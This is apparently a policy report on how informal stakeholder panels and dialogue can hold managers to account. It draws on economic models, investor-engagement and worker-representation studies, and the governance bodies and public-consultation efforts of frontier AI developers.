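If *A* is £100,000, *m* is £200,000 and *b* is £1.2 million, losing control costs the manager a net £1 million. He will therefore talk to the board as long as doing so raises his chance of losing control by no more than 10 percentage points. He would tell everything to a gentle board that raised it by five points but nothing to a strict one that raised it by 20, so shareholders may be better off with the gentle board.

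Shareholders benefit from a friendly board when the chief executive cares moderately about control, especially if the directors have little chance of learning the facts without him. If he cares little about control, he will be open even with the most independent board, so shareholders should choose that one. If he cares about it a great deal, keeping him talking would require a board so compliant that shareholders do better to give up on his candour and let an independent board find out what it can.

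An informal panel is about as friendly as an overseer can be. It cannot overrule anyone, so *p* is close to zero, and a manager who expects useful advice has little to lose by being frank, at least if the panel won't embarrass him in print. In the model, however, frankness alone achieves little. When the chief executive keeps control, the shareholders' expected loss comes partly from his not knowing enough and partly from his wanting something different from what they want. Advice reduces only the first part. Even with perfect advice, he would still aim for his own preferred project, only more accurately. A panel without powers may therefore correct managers' mistakes, but it cannot stop a manager who understands what customers want and would rather spend the money on something else.

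Adams and Ferreira point out that the trade-off disappears if one board advises and another monitors, roughly as in companies with a separate supervisory board. A sponsor could copy this by having a small group of users advise managers in private while a different body, such as a regulator, monitors them. However, the advisers would have to keep secrets from the monitoring body, and an adviser who heard about a dangerous fault should not agree to keep it secret.

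The model is theoretical, and Adams and Ferreira accept that it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. They also rule out contracts that punish a chief executive for withholding information, partly because directors may not know what information they need. Panels can partly get around this by listing documents that the firm must supply, such as those on its maintenance backlog, but the list will not cover problems that nobody outside the firm has thought of.

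### When a promise is worth keeping

The model covers a single decision. Supporters of dialogue could fairly object that panels meet managers repeatedly, so a manager who breaks a promise has to face the same people at a later meeting.

Suppose that he would gain *g* by breaking it, and that a good relationship with the panel is worth *v* to him in each period. He gives next period's benefits a weight of δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that is lower if he is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. If breaking the promise ends the relationship for good, he loses vδ next period, vδ² in the one after, and so on. The sum of that series is vδ/(1 − δ), so he keeps the promise when

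g ≤ v × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

If breaking the promise would gain the manager five times what the relationship is worth to him in a year (*g* = 5 and *v* = 1), he will keep the promise only if δ, the weight he puts on next year, is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. This is hard to meet when panel members keep leaving. Suppose δ would be 0.95 if nobody left, but the manager values only his relationship with the members he knows. If half of them leave every year, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48.

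| Members' terms (staggered) | Share who stay each year | δ | Largest gain the manager will give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 50% | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Four years | 75% | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| Ten years | 90% | 0.86 | 5.9 |
| No turnover | 100% | 0.95 | 19 |

With two-year terms, the relationship can protect a promise only if the manager would lose less by keeping it than a year's goodwill is worth to him. Ten-year terms would protect the larger promise, but by then the members would hardly be typical customers. The problem is worse if everyone's term ends on the same known date, because the manager then has no reason to keep a promise that falls due after the last meeting. Members who see this will not reward him for good behaviour at the meeting before, and the same reasoning, applied to each earlier meeting in turn, can end cooperation altogether.

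Managers should therefore have a relationship with the panel rather than with particular members. If a long-serving chair or secretariat keeps the challenge log and briefs each new group, this year's members will confront a manager who broke a promise to last year's. Managers leave too, so the log should record promises as the firm's rather than one executive's. But the expectation of dealing with each other again helps sustain any bargain, including the secret ones in Tirole's model of collusion, so a manager and a panel secretary who expect to work together for ten years can also rely on each other to keep quiet.

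A penalty has the same effect as patience. With two-year terms, the relationship is worth 0.9 to the manager, so a fine or a public scandal that left him another 4.1 worse off would be enough to secure the promise worth 5, though the dialogue would then no longer be informal.

### Investors who talk to managers

Most of the good evidence on private dialogue comes from investors. *The Economics of Investor Engagement* (2026) lists three ways large investors influence companies: voting, selling their shares, and talking to managers. The evidence needs careful handling because an investor who talks can still vote or sell if talking fails.

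Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, read the letters between TIAA-CREF, an American pension fund for teachers and academics, and 45 companies it contacted between 1992 and 1996. The fund reached an agreement in more than 95% of cases, and in more than 70% it did so without a shareholder vote. Carleton and colleagues independently confirmed that at least 87% of the companies had taken steps to comply.

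Quiet persuasion may not explain this apparent success, because the companies knew the fund had a proposal it could put to shareholders. The subjects were also matters of governance, such as who sat on the board and whether shareholders voted in secret. A company might well make such minor promises to avoid an awkward annual meeting.

Becht and colleagues studied a British fund run by Hermes, which belonged to BT's pension scheme. The fund bought extra shares in underperforming companies and pressed them to change. The researchers saw its letters, minutes and call recordings from 1998 to 2004. It engaged with 30 of the 41 companies it invested in, and in more than half of those 30 it sought to replace the chief executive or the chairman. The researchers credited Hermes with a change only if it had listed the change as an aim before investing and had then proposed it to the company's managers.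 After fees, the fund beat the market by 4.9% a year, and the researchers attribute about 90% of its returns to what the engagements achieved.

Almost all of Hermes's engagement with managers happened in private, so it looks like dialogue. Becht and colleagues think it partly reflected Hermes's ability to call a special meeting of shareholders, alone or with others. Cooperative talks were also less profitable than mixed or confrontational ones. We would expect this if pressure caused much of the change, although cooperative managers may have had less to put right. The study covers one fund and does not measure effects on employees or anyone else who held no shares.

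Investors with votes often fail when they ask for something outside governance. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 attempts by one large investor to change 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Karakaş (2015) reports in *Active Ownership* that 18% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate was 24% on governance and 13% on environmental and social questions, which also took more contacts on average. Success typically took a year or more. Over the year after first contact, share returns were 7.1% above those of companies of similar size where the attempt succeeded, and did not detectably change where it failed.

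One of their results does favour the relationship theory, as an earlier success with a company made the next attempt more likely to succeed. Trust could explain this, but so could the fact that some companies are easier to persuade than others. The investor's methods also included voting its shares, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2015), so it was not relying on conversation alone.

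#### Newer studies

Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that asks the world's largest corporate emitters to cut their emissions. By 2023 it had more than 700 members, who together held an average of 19.5% of the shares in the companies they targeted. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compared those companies with similar ones that the coalition did not target and found no significant effect on what they disclosed or on the carbon intensity of their production.

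Companies targeted by the investor coalition set more ambitious medium- and long-term climate targets, but not short-term ones. Most of the effect came from 61 companies that investors had added at their own discretion. The original 100 were chosen by formula as the biggest emitters, so investors could not have favoured companies that were about to improve anyway. Among those 100, the effect was small. Companies in which the coalition owned more shares did not respond more strongly. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition, which if anything would incline him to a more favourable verdict.

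The best experiment, reported in Heeb and Kölbel's *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (2025), tested a single letter. A provider of climate indices, which investment funds copy, had a public rule that would gradually remove any company without an approved climate target by 2030. Its chief executive wrote to the chairs of 300 companies, drawn at random from 1,227 without a target, to point out the rule. After a year, 21.0% of the 300 had set or committed to a target, compared with 15.7% of the rest. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

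The updated summary of *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024) puts the letter's effect on targets at 6.4 percentage points within two years and reports that the letter cut reported emissions by about 18% after four. If only 6.4% of companies changed their minds about targets, they could not have lowered average emissions by 18% even by shutting down. Either the letter also affected many companies whose targets stayed the same, or the emissions estimate is too high. Because the letter reminded companies of a penalty that was already public, it is good evidence that managers overlook such threats but weak evidence that they respond to requests that carry no penalty.

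American regulators have since made it riskier for big investors to tie their votes to what they ask of companies in meetings. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance under which an investor with more than 5% of a company may face heavier disclosure duties if it presses for changes, for example by hinting that its vote depends on them. *BlackRock, Vanguard trim company meetings under new SEC rules* (The Star, 2025) reports that BlackRock's meetings with companies fell by 28%, to 2,584, in the year to June. A consultant who advises companies on shareholder votes blamed the guidance entirely, and added that investors now say less about how they will vote even when they meet. It would be worth studying whether companies' behaviour changes as a result. If it barely does, the threat of a vote may have mattered less than it seems.

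Private meetings with companies seem to give investors useful information. *The Benefits of Access* (Becht, Franks and Wagner, 2021) analysed records of such meetings between a fund manager and the companies it invested in. Company managers mostly conveyed impressions and judgements, and only 0.4% of meetings touched on confidential information that could move the share price. Fund managers traded more after unusually good or bad meetings, and portfolios based on the meetings could beat the market. Panellists do not own the firm, so they have no shares to sell if they come away with a bad impression of its chief executive.

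Even shareholders do not always get much dialogue with managers. The companies interviewed for *The Four Dialogues* (Atack, 2019) said that governance took up only 15% to 25% of the time they spent on investors, and that much of this went on checklists and votes at the annual meeting. Panel members who own no shares should not assume that managers will give them more time.

### Workers with seats

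Employees are the best-studied group affected by a firm they do not own. The studies concern board seats and legal rights, which are stronger than informal dialogue. If even these have little effect on what managers do, informal dialogue alone is unlikely to have more.

Until 1994, German law gave workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of most stock corporations. A reform that August exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded just before the reform with those founded just after. Workers' seats had no detectable effect on wages or on the share of the firm's income that went to labour. Firms with worker directors did not invest less, as critics had predicted, and may have invested more. The result fits the idea that a minority of seats improves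 trust without shifting income between owners and workers. But German workers also have unions and works councils to fight for their pay, so board seats may have added little.

The Finnish case comes closer to dialogue. From 1991, a law gave employees in Finnish firms with at least 150 staff the right to demand representation on the board or an advisory council. Its main purpose was to get employees and managers talking. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compares these firms with smaller ones before and after the law. Productivity and firms' chances of survival rose slightly. Workers were no less likely to quit, and their pay, health and job security improved a little at most. In interviews and surveys, participants described representation as a way of sharing information rather than a source of power.

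These results fit the friendly-board model, which predicts fewer mistakes and much the same division of the gains. But Finnish managers could not cancel the meetings when they tired of them, because employees had a legal right to attend.

Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegians earn more in firms where workers sit on the board. But such firms also tend to be large and unionised, and the advantage largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for that. Similarly, a survey showing that companies with panels treat customers better would not establish that the panels were the cause, because those companies may differ from others in other ways.

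### Patients who talked to their clinics

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Uganda, where patients could not dismiss or fine the staff of public clinics. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson randomly divided 50 rural clinics into two groups. In the communities served by one group, residents received a report card on their clinic's performance, met its staff, and agreed with them on a plan that residents would monitor. A year later, deaths of children under five were about a third lower in those communities than in the others.

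That effect is surprisingly large for a few meetings, and a bigger study did not reproduce it. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tried a similar programme with 376 Ugandan health centres. Treatment improved modestly and patients were more satisfied, but the researchers found no effect on child deaths or on how many people used the centres. Child mortality in Uganda had fallen considerably between the two studies, so the programme may have had less room to reduce it.

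In a follow-up to the first experiment, Björkman, Svensson and Damien de Walque also tested meetings without the report cards. The meetings alone had no effect on care or health. The researchers suspect that without figures on the staff's own performance, residents could not tell which failings to raise. If so, a sponsor with little money should buy data before paying for more meetings. This evidence comes from public clinics in poor villages, where staff were often absent, and it may not apply to a company whose managers come in every day and answer to shareholders.

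### Committees that speak for pension savers

Britain has tried something like a standing panel across a whole industry. In 2013 the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, studied workplace pensions, in which employers choose the provider and employees pay the charges. It concluded that competition could not protect savers, who rarely understood what they were paying. Since April 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required most insurers that provide these pensions to have an independent governance committee.

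Each committee has at least five members, and most of them, including the chair, must be independent of the provider. They act for savers and judge whether the pension gives value for money. The provider pays for the committee and can reject its advice, but must give reasons. The committee works mostly by talking to the provider, but if it is not satisfied it can go to the FCA, tell savers and employers, or publish its concerns.

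Charges fell. In a government survey of 2013, workplace pensions of the kind that the committees now oversee cost savers an average of 0.84% of their fund each year. By 2020 the average charge in pensions that qualified for automatic enrolment was 0.48%. On a fund of £20,000, the difference comes to £72 a year. The two surveys covered different mixes of schemes, however, and the committees had plenty of company:

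- In the month that the committees began, the government capped charges at 0.75% for the default funds in which most employees end up.
- A year later it banned providers from charging people more after they left the employer, and from using savers' money to pay commission to advisers.
- Automatic enrolment brought in millions of new savers, which spread fixed costs more thinly, and the state-backed provider Nest competed for them at low prices.

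Average charges for newly created schemes had also been falling before any committee existed, from 0.79% in 2001 to 0.51% in 2012. As savers moved from old schemes to new ones, the overall average would have fallen towards 0.5% even without the committees.

Older schemes that employers no longer used for automatic enrolment offer a better test, because the cap did not apply to them. An industry audit in 2014 found about £26 billion of savings potentially exposed to charges above 1%, and the committees' first big task was to reduce those charges. The FCA and the pensions department reported good progress in a 2016 review, though some providers had been slow. The committees probably deserve some of the credit, but the audit had already embarrassed the providers, and ministers could have extended the cap if providers had not acted.

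In 2020 the FCA reviewed the committees and found large differences in how well they challenged their providers. Smaller providers may instead have an outside firm do the committee's job, and these arrangements were generally weaker. The FCA, which had by then watched the committees work for five years, told them to compare their provider with others, and to inform the employer directly if savers would be better off elsewhere and the provider did nothing about it. This gave the committees better figures and a way to threaten providers with the loss of customers.

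### What dialogue can be trusted with

Informal dialogue probably corrects mistakes. Finnish firms gained a little from it, and one of the Ugandan experiments found a large gain. It works best when members have good data and the change costs managers little, as with clearer bills or a better time for repairs. When managers already know what people want and would have to pay for it, nobody has yet shown that conversation alone changes what they do. In nearly all the successful cases, somebody could vote, sell, publish or call in a regulator. The negotiated utility plans in Scotland and Australia fit this pattern, since a regulator would have decided if the talks had failed.

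This does not prove that dialogue fails, because investors resort to confrontation in the hardest cases and it is difficult to see what quiet talks prevented. Still, a sponsor should not pay for a panel on the assumption that goodwill will lead to influence. The mandate should specify what happens if the firm breaks any promise that would cost it serious money to keep.

A proper test would separate the conversation from the threat. Heeb and Kölbel's experiment is a good model, because they announced their method in advance, chose companies by lot and took the results from a public register that neither the companies nor the index provider controlled. A regulator could do the same with organisations that are numerous enough, such as England's care homes, by dividing them at random into three groups:

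1. Managers receive figures on how residents and families rate the home.
2. Managers receive the same figures and meet a panel of residents and families every quarter, in private.
3. Managers do all of this, and the panel can also publish its findings and ask the regulator to inspect.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of conversation, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the threat. The outcome should be one an outsider can verify, such as whether the home fixed its three most common complaints within a year. If 20% of homes would do so anyway, the regulator would need about 290 homes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%. The trial should run for at least three years, long enough for some panellists and managers to leave, so that it also tests whether promises are kept after the people who made them have gone.

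## What frontier AI developers have in place now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have given real powers to small groups of eminent people whom users did not choose. They have also asked large groups of ordinary people for their opinions, but gave them no further role.

Three existing bodies come closest to a representative panel.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What they can see | Strongest power |
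|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Advance notice of certain major decisions | Electing and removing most of the board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The company's safety work and, through the committee's chair, its board meetings | Stopping the release of a model |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A committee of members, confirmed by trustees | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Ordering Meta to restore or remove a post |

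### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Users cannot enforce this duty in court, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

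The trust is supposed to make directors take the wider duty seriously. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By the time the company prepared to sell shares to the public, they could elect a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026).

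#### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The boards of American health centres also choose their own new members, and tend to choose people like themselves. Anthropic's trustees seem to do the same. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, Richard Fontaine is a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former judge of California's Supreme Court. Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in the summer of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. His appointment appears to bring the trust to its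 planned five members.

The trustees have reputations to lose and own no shares in the company, so they are probably hard to buy. But nobody outside the company and the trust had a say in choosing them, and they don't resemble Claude's users. They represent the public only in the sense that they are supposed to serve its interests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts whether they have the right expertise, and says the trust looks like a body for good governance and "not an AI safety body".

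#### What the trust can do

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Governors of NHS foundation trusts have a similar power to choose non-executive directors, but patients and local people elect most of the governors.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Amodei able to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not count on winning a vote because the trust had not filled the seat that would have given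 them a majority.

The trust must get advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. These notices cover much less than the routine documents a panel needs. Trustees may see more in practice, since they also advise managers on AI's risks, but outsiders have had trouble finding out whether they do. As late as 22 October, a Wall Street Journal article, republished in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), complained that the rules governing the trust were undisclosed.

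#### Who can overrule it

The share classes described in the prospectus also limit the trust's power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees hold a separate class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

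The founders include Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is president and chair of the board. The managers the trust oversees can therefore override it if their staff agree. Water companies could close their challenge groups more easily, but the weakness is similar, and a user panel's mandate should avoid it.

The arrangement makes more sense as a defence against investors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and new shareholders might want profits sooner than is safe. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes further defences, including staggered elections for directors once most of the founders have left. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former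 White House official. These defences could stop shareholders from forcing through a dangerous decision, but they would not help a user who thinks Anthropic's managers have made one.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to split into a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, the OpenAI Group. The foundation owns about a quarter of the Group, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. It controls the Group through its right to appoint and remove directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

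The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation's board. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Kolter is not a director of the Group but can attend its board meetings. Under the 2025 agreement, the committee can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits, which gives it more power over individual products than Anthropic's trust has.

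The committee's independence is less certain, because when the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The other committee members were therefore checking a company they helped direct.

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. He had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and was later one of the first five trustees at Anthropic. Few people can judge whether an advanced model is safe, so this overlap is not surprising, but it suggests that the two companies draw their overseers from a small group. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

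Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That would be easier with a public record of which releases the committee had questioned and what OpenAI changed as a result.

The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can hold OpenAI to its agreement, are the closest thing to representatives of the public in this structure, though they are outside the company. But voters choose an attorney general for many reasons, and ChatGPT users in other states and countries have no vote. The attorneys general also have no duty to consult users before deciding whether OpenAI has kept the agreement.

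OpenAI also has advisers on narrower subjects. In October 2025 it appointed eight experts to a council on well-being and AI, to advise on matters such as how a chatbot should treat people in distress. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of the three bodies that hears complaints from users. It reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2020 the company chose four co-chairs, who then helped it choose 16 more members. These first 20 members were mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former officials, including a former prime minister of Denmark. A committee of existing members now selects candidates, and trustees confirm them.

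Meta put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot withdraw the money. As with BP's fund for its Indonesian panel, though, the company still decides whether to refill the trust.

Meta must obey the Oversight Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's wider recommendations, normally within 60 days. The rulings reach very few users. In 2022 the board received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions. Its recommendations can affect far more people. In February 2024 the board criticised Meta's rules on manipulated media after reviewing an altered video of President Biden, and Meta soon began to label a wider range of AI-generated images and video.

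Meta has also not told the board everything it should have. In 2021 the board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra protection from removal. Documents leaked to a newspaper had revealed the extent of the system. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. Meta had carried out many of the board's recommendations and had to explain when it rejected one, but it could still make its largest policy change in years without the board's approval.

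A frontier AI developer could copy the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and the company's duty to reply to the board's recommendations. It could not simply send its AI decisions to this board, because the board's binding power covers only posts. If someone publishes a fake video made with Meta's AI, the board may be able to order its removal, but it cannot order Meta to delay releasing the model that made the video or ask to see the model's safety tests before release.

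### What the other developers had promised

Most developers had written down much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It scored each document on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

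The researchers found that independent oversight was "largely absent". Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive role responsible for risk. Three other companies mentioned something similar, and the median score on this measure was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who work for the company but check its other departments. Few documents made clear who could veto a release, and they qualified many important actions with phrases such as "as appropriate". South East Water's managers also said "as appropriate" when panel members asked who would speak for the company in an outage.

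These scores measure written promises, so a company can score well with a precise document that it ignores, or badly despite good practices if its document is vague. Some of the researchers had helped write the standard they applied. But immature science is a weak excuse for low scores on risk governance, because steps such as appointing an auditor don't require scientific advances. A company that combined its rivals' best practices would have scored 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%.

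A company could get a perfect score without involving any users. The governance criteria cover decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. They concern whether someone competent is checking, so specialists alone could satisfy them.

Rules in California and Europe now refer to these documents, but neither set of rules gives users a way to demand an answer from developers. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish the documents and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

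### Asking the public once

AI companies have consulted more ordinary people than any standing panel could include. The results are more informative than a panel's opinions would be, but participants have had little power to follow up on them.

**Collective Constitutional AI** came closest to giving the public control over a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. Anthropic turned the widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles that it uses to train a model.

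About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing list. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. This was good evidence that following the public's rules need not make a model less useful.

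The public's model remained an experiment, but Anthropic took one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The new document may serve disabled users just as well, but the 1,000 participants had no meeting where they could ask whether it does.

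OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries, who compared possible answers from a chatbot and explained which they preferred. OpenAI checked their choices against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with it. Where they did not, OpenAI made some changes, put off others and rejected the rest. It published its reasons, which some water companies did not do for their challenge groups. But OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered, and participants could not dispute its reasons.

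Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run forums in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then take the survey again. In October 2023 it held one for Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave and use personal information. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users knew. In 2025 the lab announced a shared forum with companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users.

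It is hard to tell what the 2023 forum changed. Meta's assistant began remembering details from users' chats in early 2025, which is consistent with what participants had said. But memory also makes an assistant more useful and keeps people coming back, so Meta had good reason to add it anyway. A challenge log that recorded who else wanted the change would have made this problem obvious. The forum's influence would be clearer if Meta had given up something profitable because the forum opposed it.

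The company gave up little authority in each of these exercises. It chose the question and the date, and it decided afterwards what the answer meant. A standing panel would choose some of its own questions, including whether the company had kept the promises it made after the last exercise.

### Why participation rarely reaches decisions

In 2023 Lara Groves and colleagues published a study based on 12 interviews with people who worked in AI companies or specialised in public participation. Most interviewees thought involving the public was a good idea, but it was expensive and depended on scattered enthusiasts, and companies had little incentive to publish what they did. Some interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted. It was also hard to know whom to consult about a general-purpose model, which a student, a nurse and a programmer might all use for different things.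 As a result, companies involved the public only piecemeal and gave them no power to make decisions.

Those interviews are now history, and companies have since run larger exercises. A later study suggests that the incentives had not changed much by 2025. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, first read 56 guidance documents from governments, charities and international bodies. These recommended involving outsiders for five reasons:

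- to share decision-making power;
- to understand how people will use a system;
- to anticipate its risks;
- to build understanding and trust;
- to let the public monitor it.

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies consulted outsiders mainly to make products more valuable to customers or to comply with rules. Such consultation might help with the second reason on the list, but it does little for the first or the last. The study also found that commercial interests discouraged anything more ambitious.

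Three quarters of the respondents came from an online service that pays people to take part in research, and the study covered many kinds of AI companies, so it is weak evidence about any particular frontier developer. Its explanation is still plausible for frontier developers. A product manager can justify a week with customers by pointing to a feature that sold better, but nobody is rewarded for inviting people who don't use the product to argue for a later release.

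### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories. He committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice a problem while a model is still in training, whereas an outside tester might see the model for only a few days before its release. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as keeping the promise on evaluators but making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

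The promise does not specify who will choose and pay the evaluators, or who can end their access. If the developer controls all three, the evaluators may withhold criticism, as the water industry's challenge groups sometimes did.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but if that procedure is vague, as many of the frameworks were, the company can pass the audit without having promised much.

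Evaluators and auditors would still supply expertise and access, which user panels usually lack. Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to remember everything a user has told it. An evaluator could test whether another person can extract those memories, and an auditor could check that the company deletes them when it says it does. Neither has special knowledge of whether people want a chatbot with such a memory, how many would feel unable to refuse it, or what they would accept in return. Users know more about that, and so do people who never use the chatbot but whose friends talk to it about them.

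Users did not choose Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's committee members. The public exercises found out what people wanted, but then ended. No frontier AI developer appears to have a standing body, chosen by its users or from among them, to which it must respond.

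## Proposals for public panels over frontier AI developers

Most proposals to give the public a standing say over frontier AI developers date from the summer and autumn of 2026, when public opinion had turned against the industry. The proposed bodies range from a council of 100 Americans to a global assembly. Experience with the water, oil and hospital panels suggests four questions to ask about each: who could abolish the panel, who picks its members, what they get to see, and what happens if the company ignores them.

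### Citizens who choose a model's rules

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would choose among the constitutions that developers train their models to follow. Its 100 members, drawn at random from across the United States, would serve for two years and begin with a three-month briefing. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would probably vet it.

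The members would then select three constitutions without drafting any themselves. Candidate constitutions could come from AI developers, from research organisations, or from members of the public who had gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would assess the candidates and report how models trained on them perform, but it would have no vote.

The federal government would require developers to adopt one of the three constitutions as a condition of its contracts. A developer could give up those contracts, or train a separate model for other customers. Frazier expects few developers to refuse, and thinks large firms and charities would also come to prefer the approved models. The choice would stand for two years, unless CAISI recalled the council because models had outgrown a constitution. The next council could keep, amend or replace all three.

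Losing government sales is a stronger sanction than any the water panels have, but the government, as the customer, decides whether to impose it. According to One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to remove safety guardrails. A government that objects to a developer's guardrails may not want a panel of 100 citizens to insist on them, so the purchasing condition would need to be in a statute that officials cannot waive.

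Choosing members by lot for two-year terms is sensible. Their information would be less independent, because developers would help write the briefing and would probably supply most of the candidate documents. If every candidate document left out the same subject, such as what a model may do with a user's secrets, members could not add it. The signature route offers some protection, but few campaigners could afford to test whether their document works in training.

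The council would have little to do after making its choice, and Frazier gives it no right to question a developer whose model breaks its constitution. The council could easily have that right, with CAISI publishing test results every six months and the council calling in the developers to explain them. Even then, a constitution covers only how the model behaves, not when the company releases a model or how much it spends on testing.

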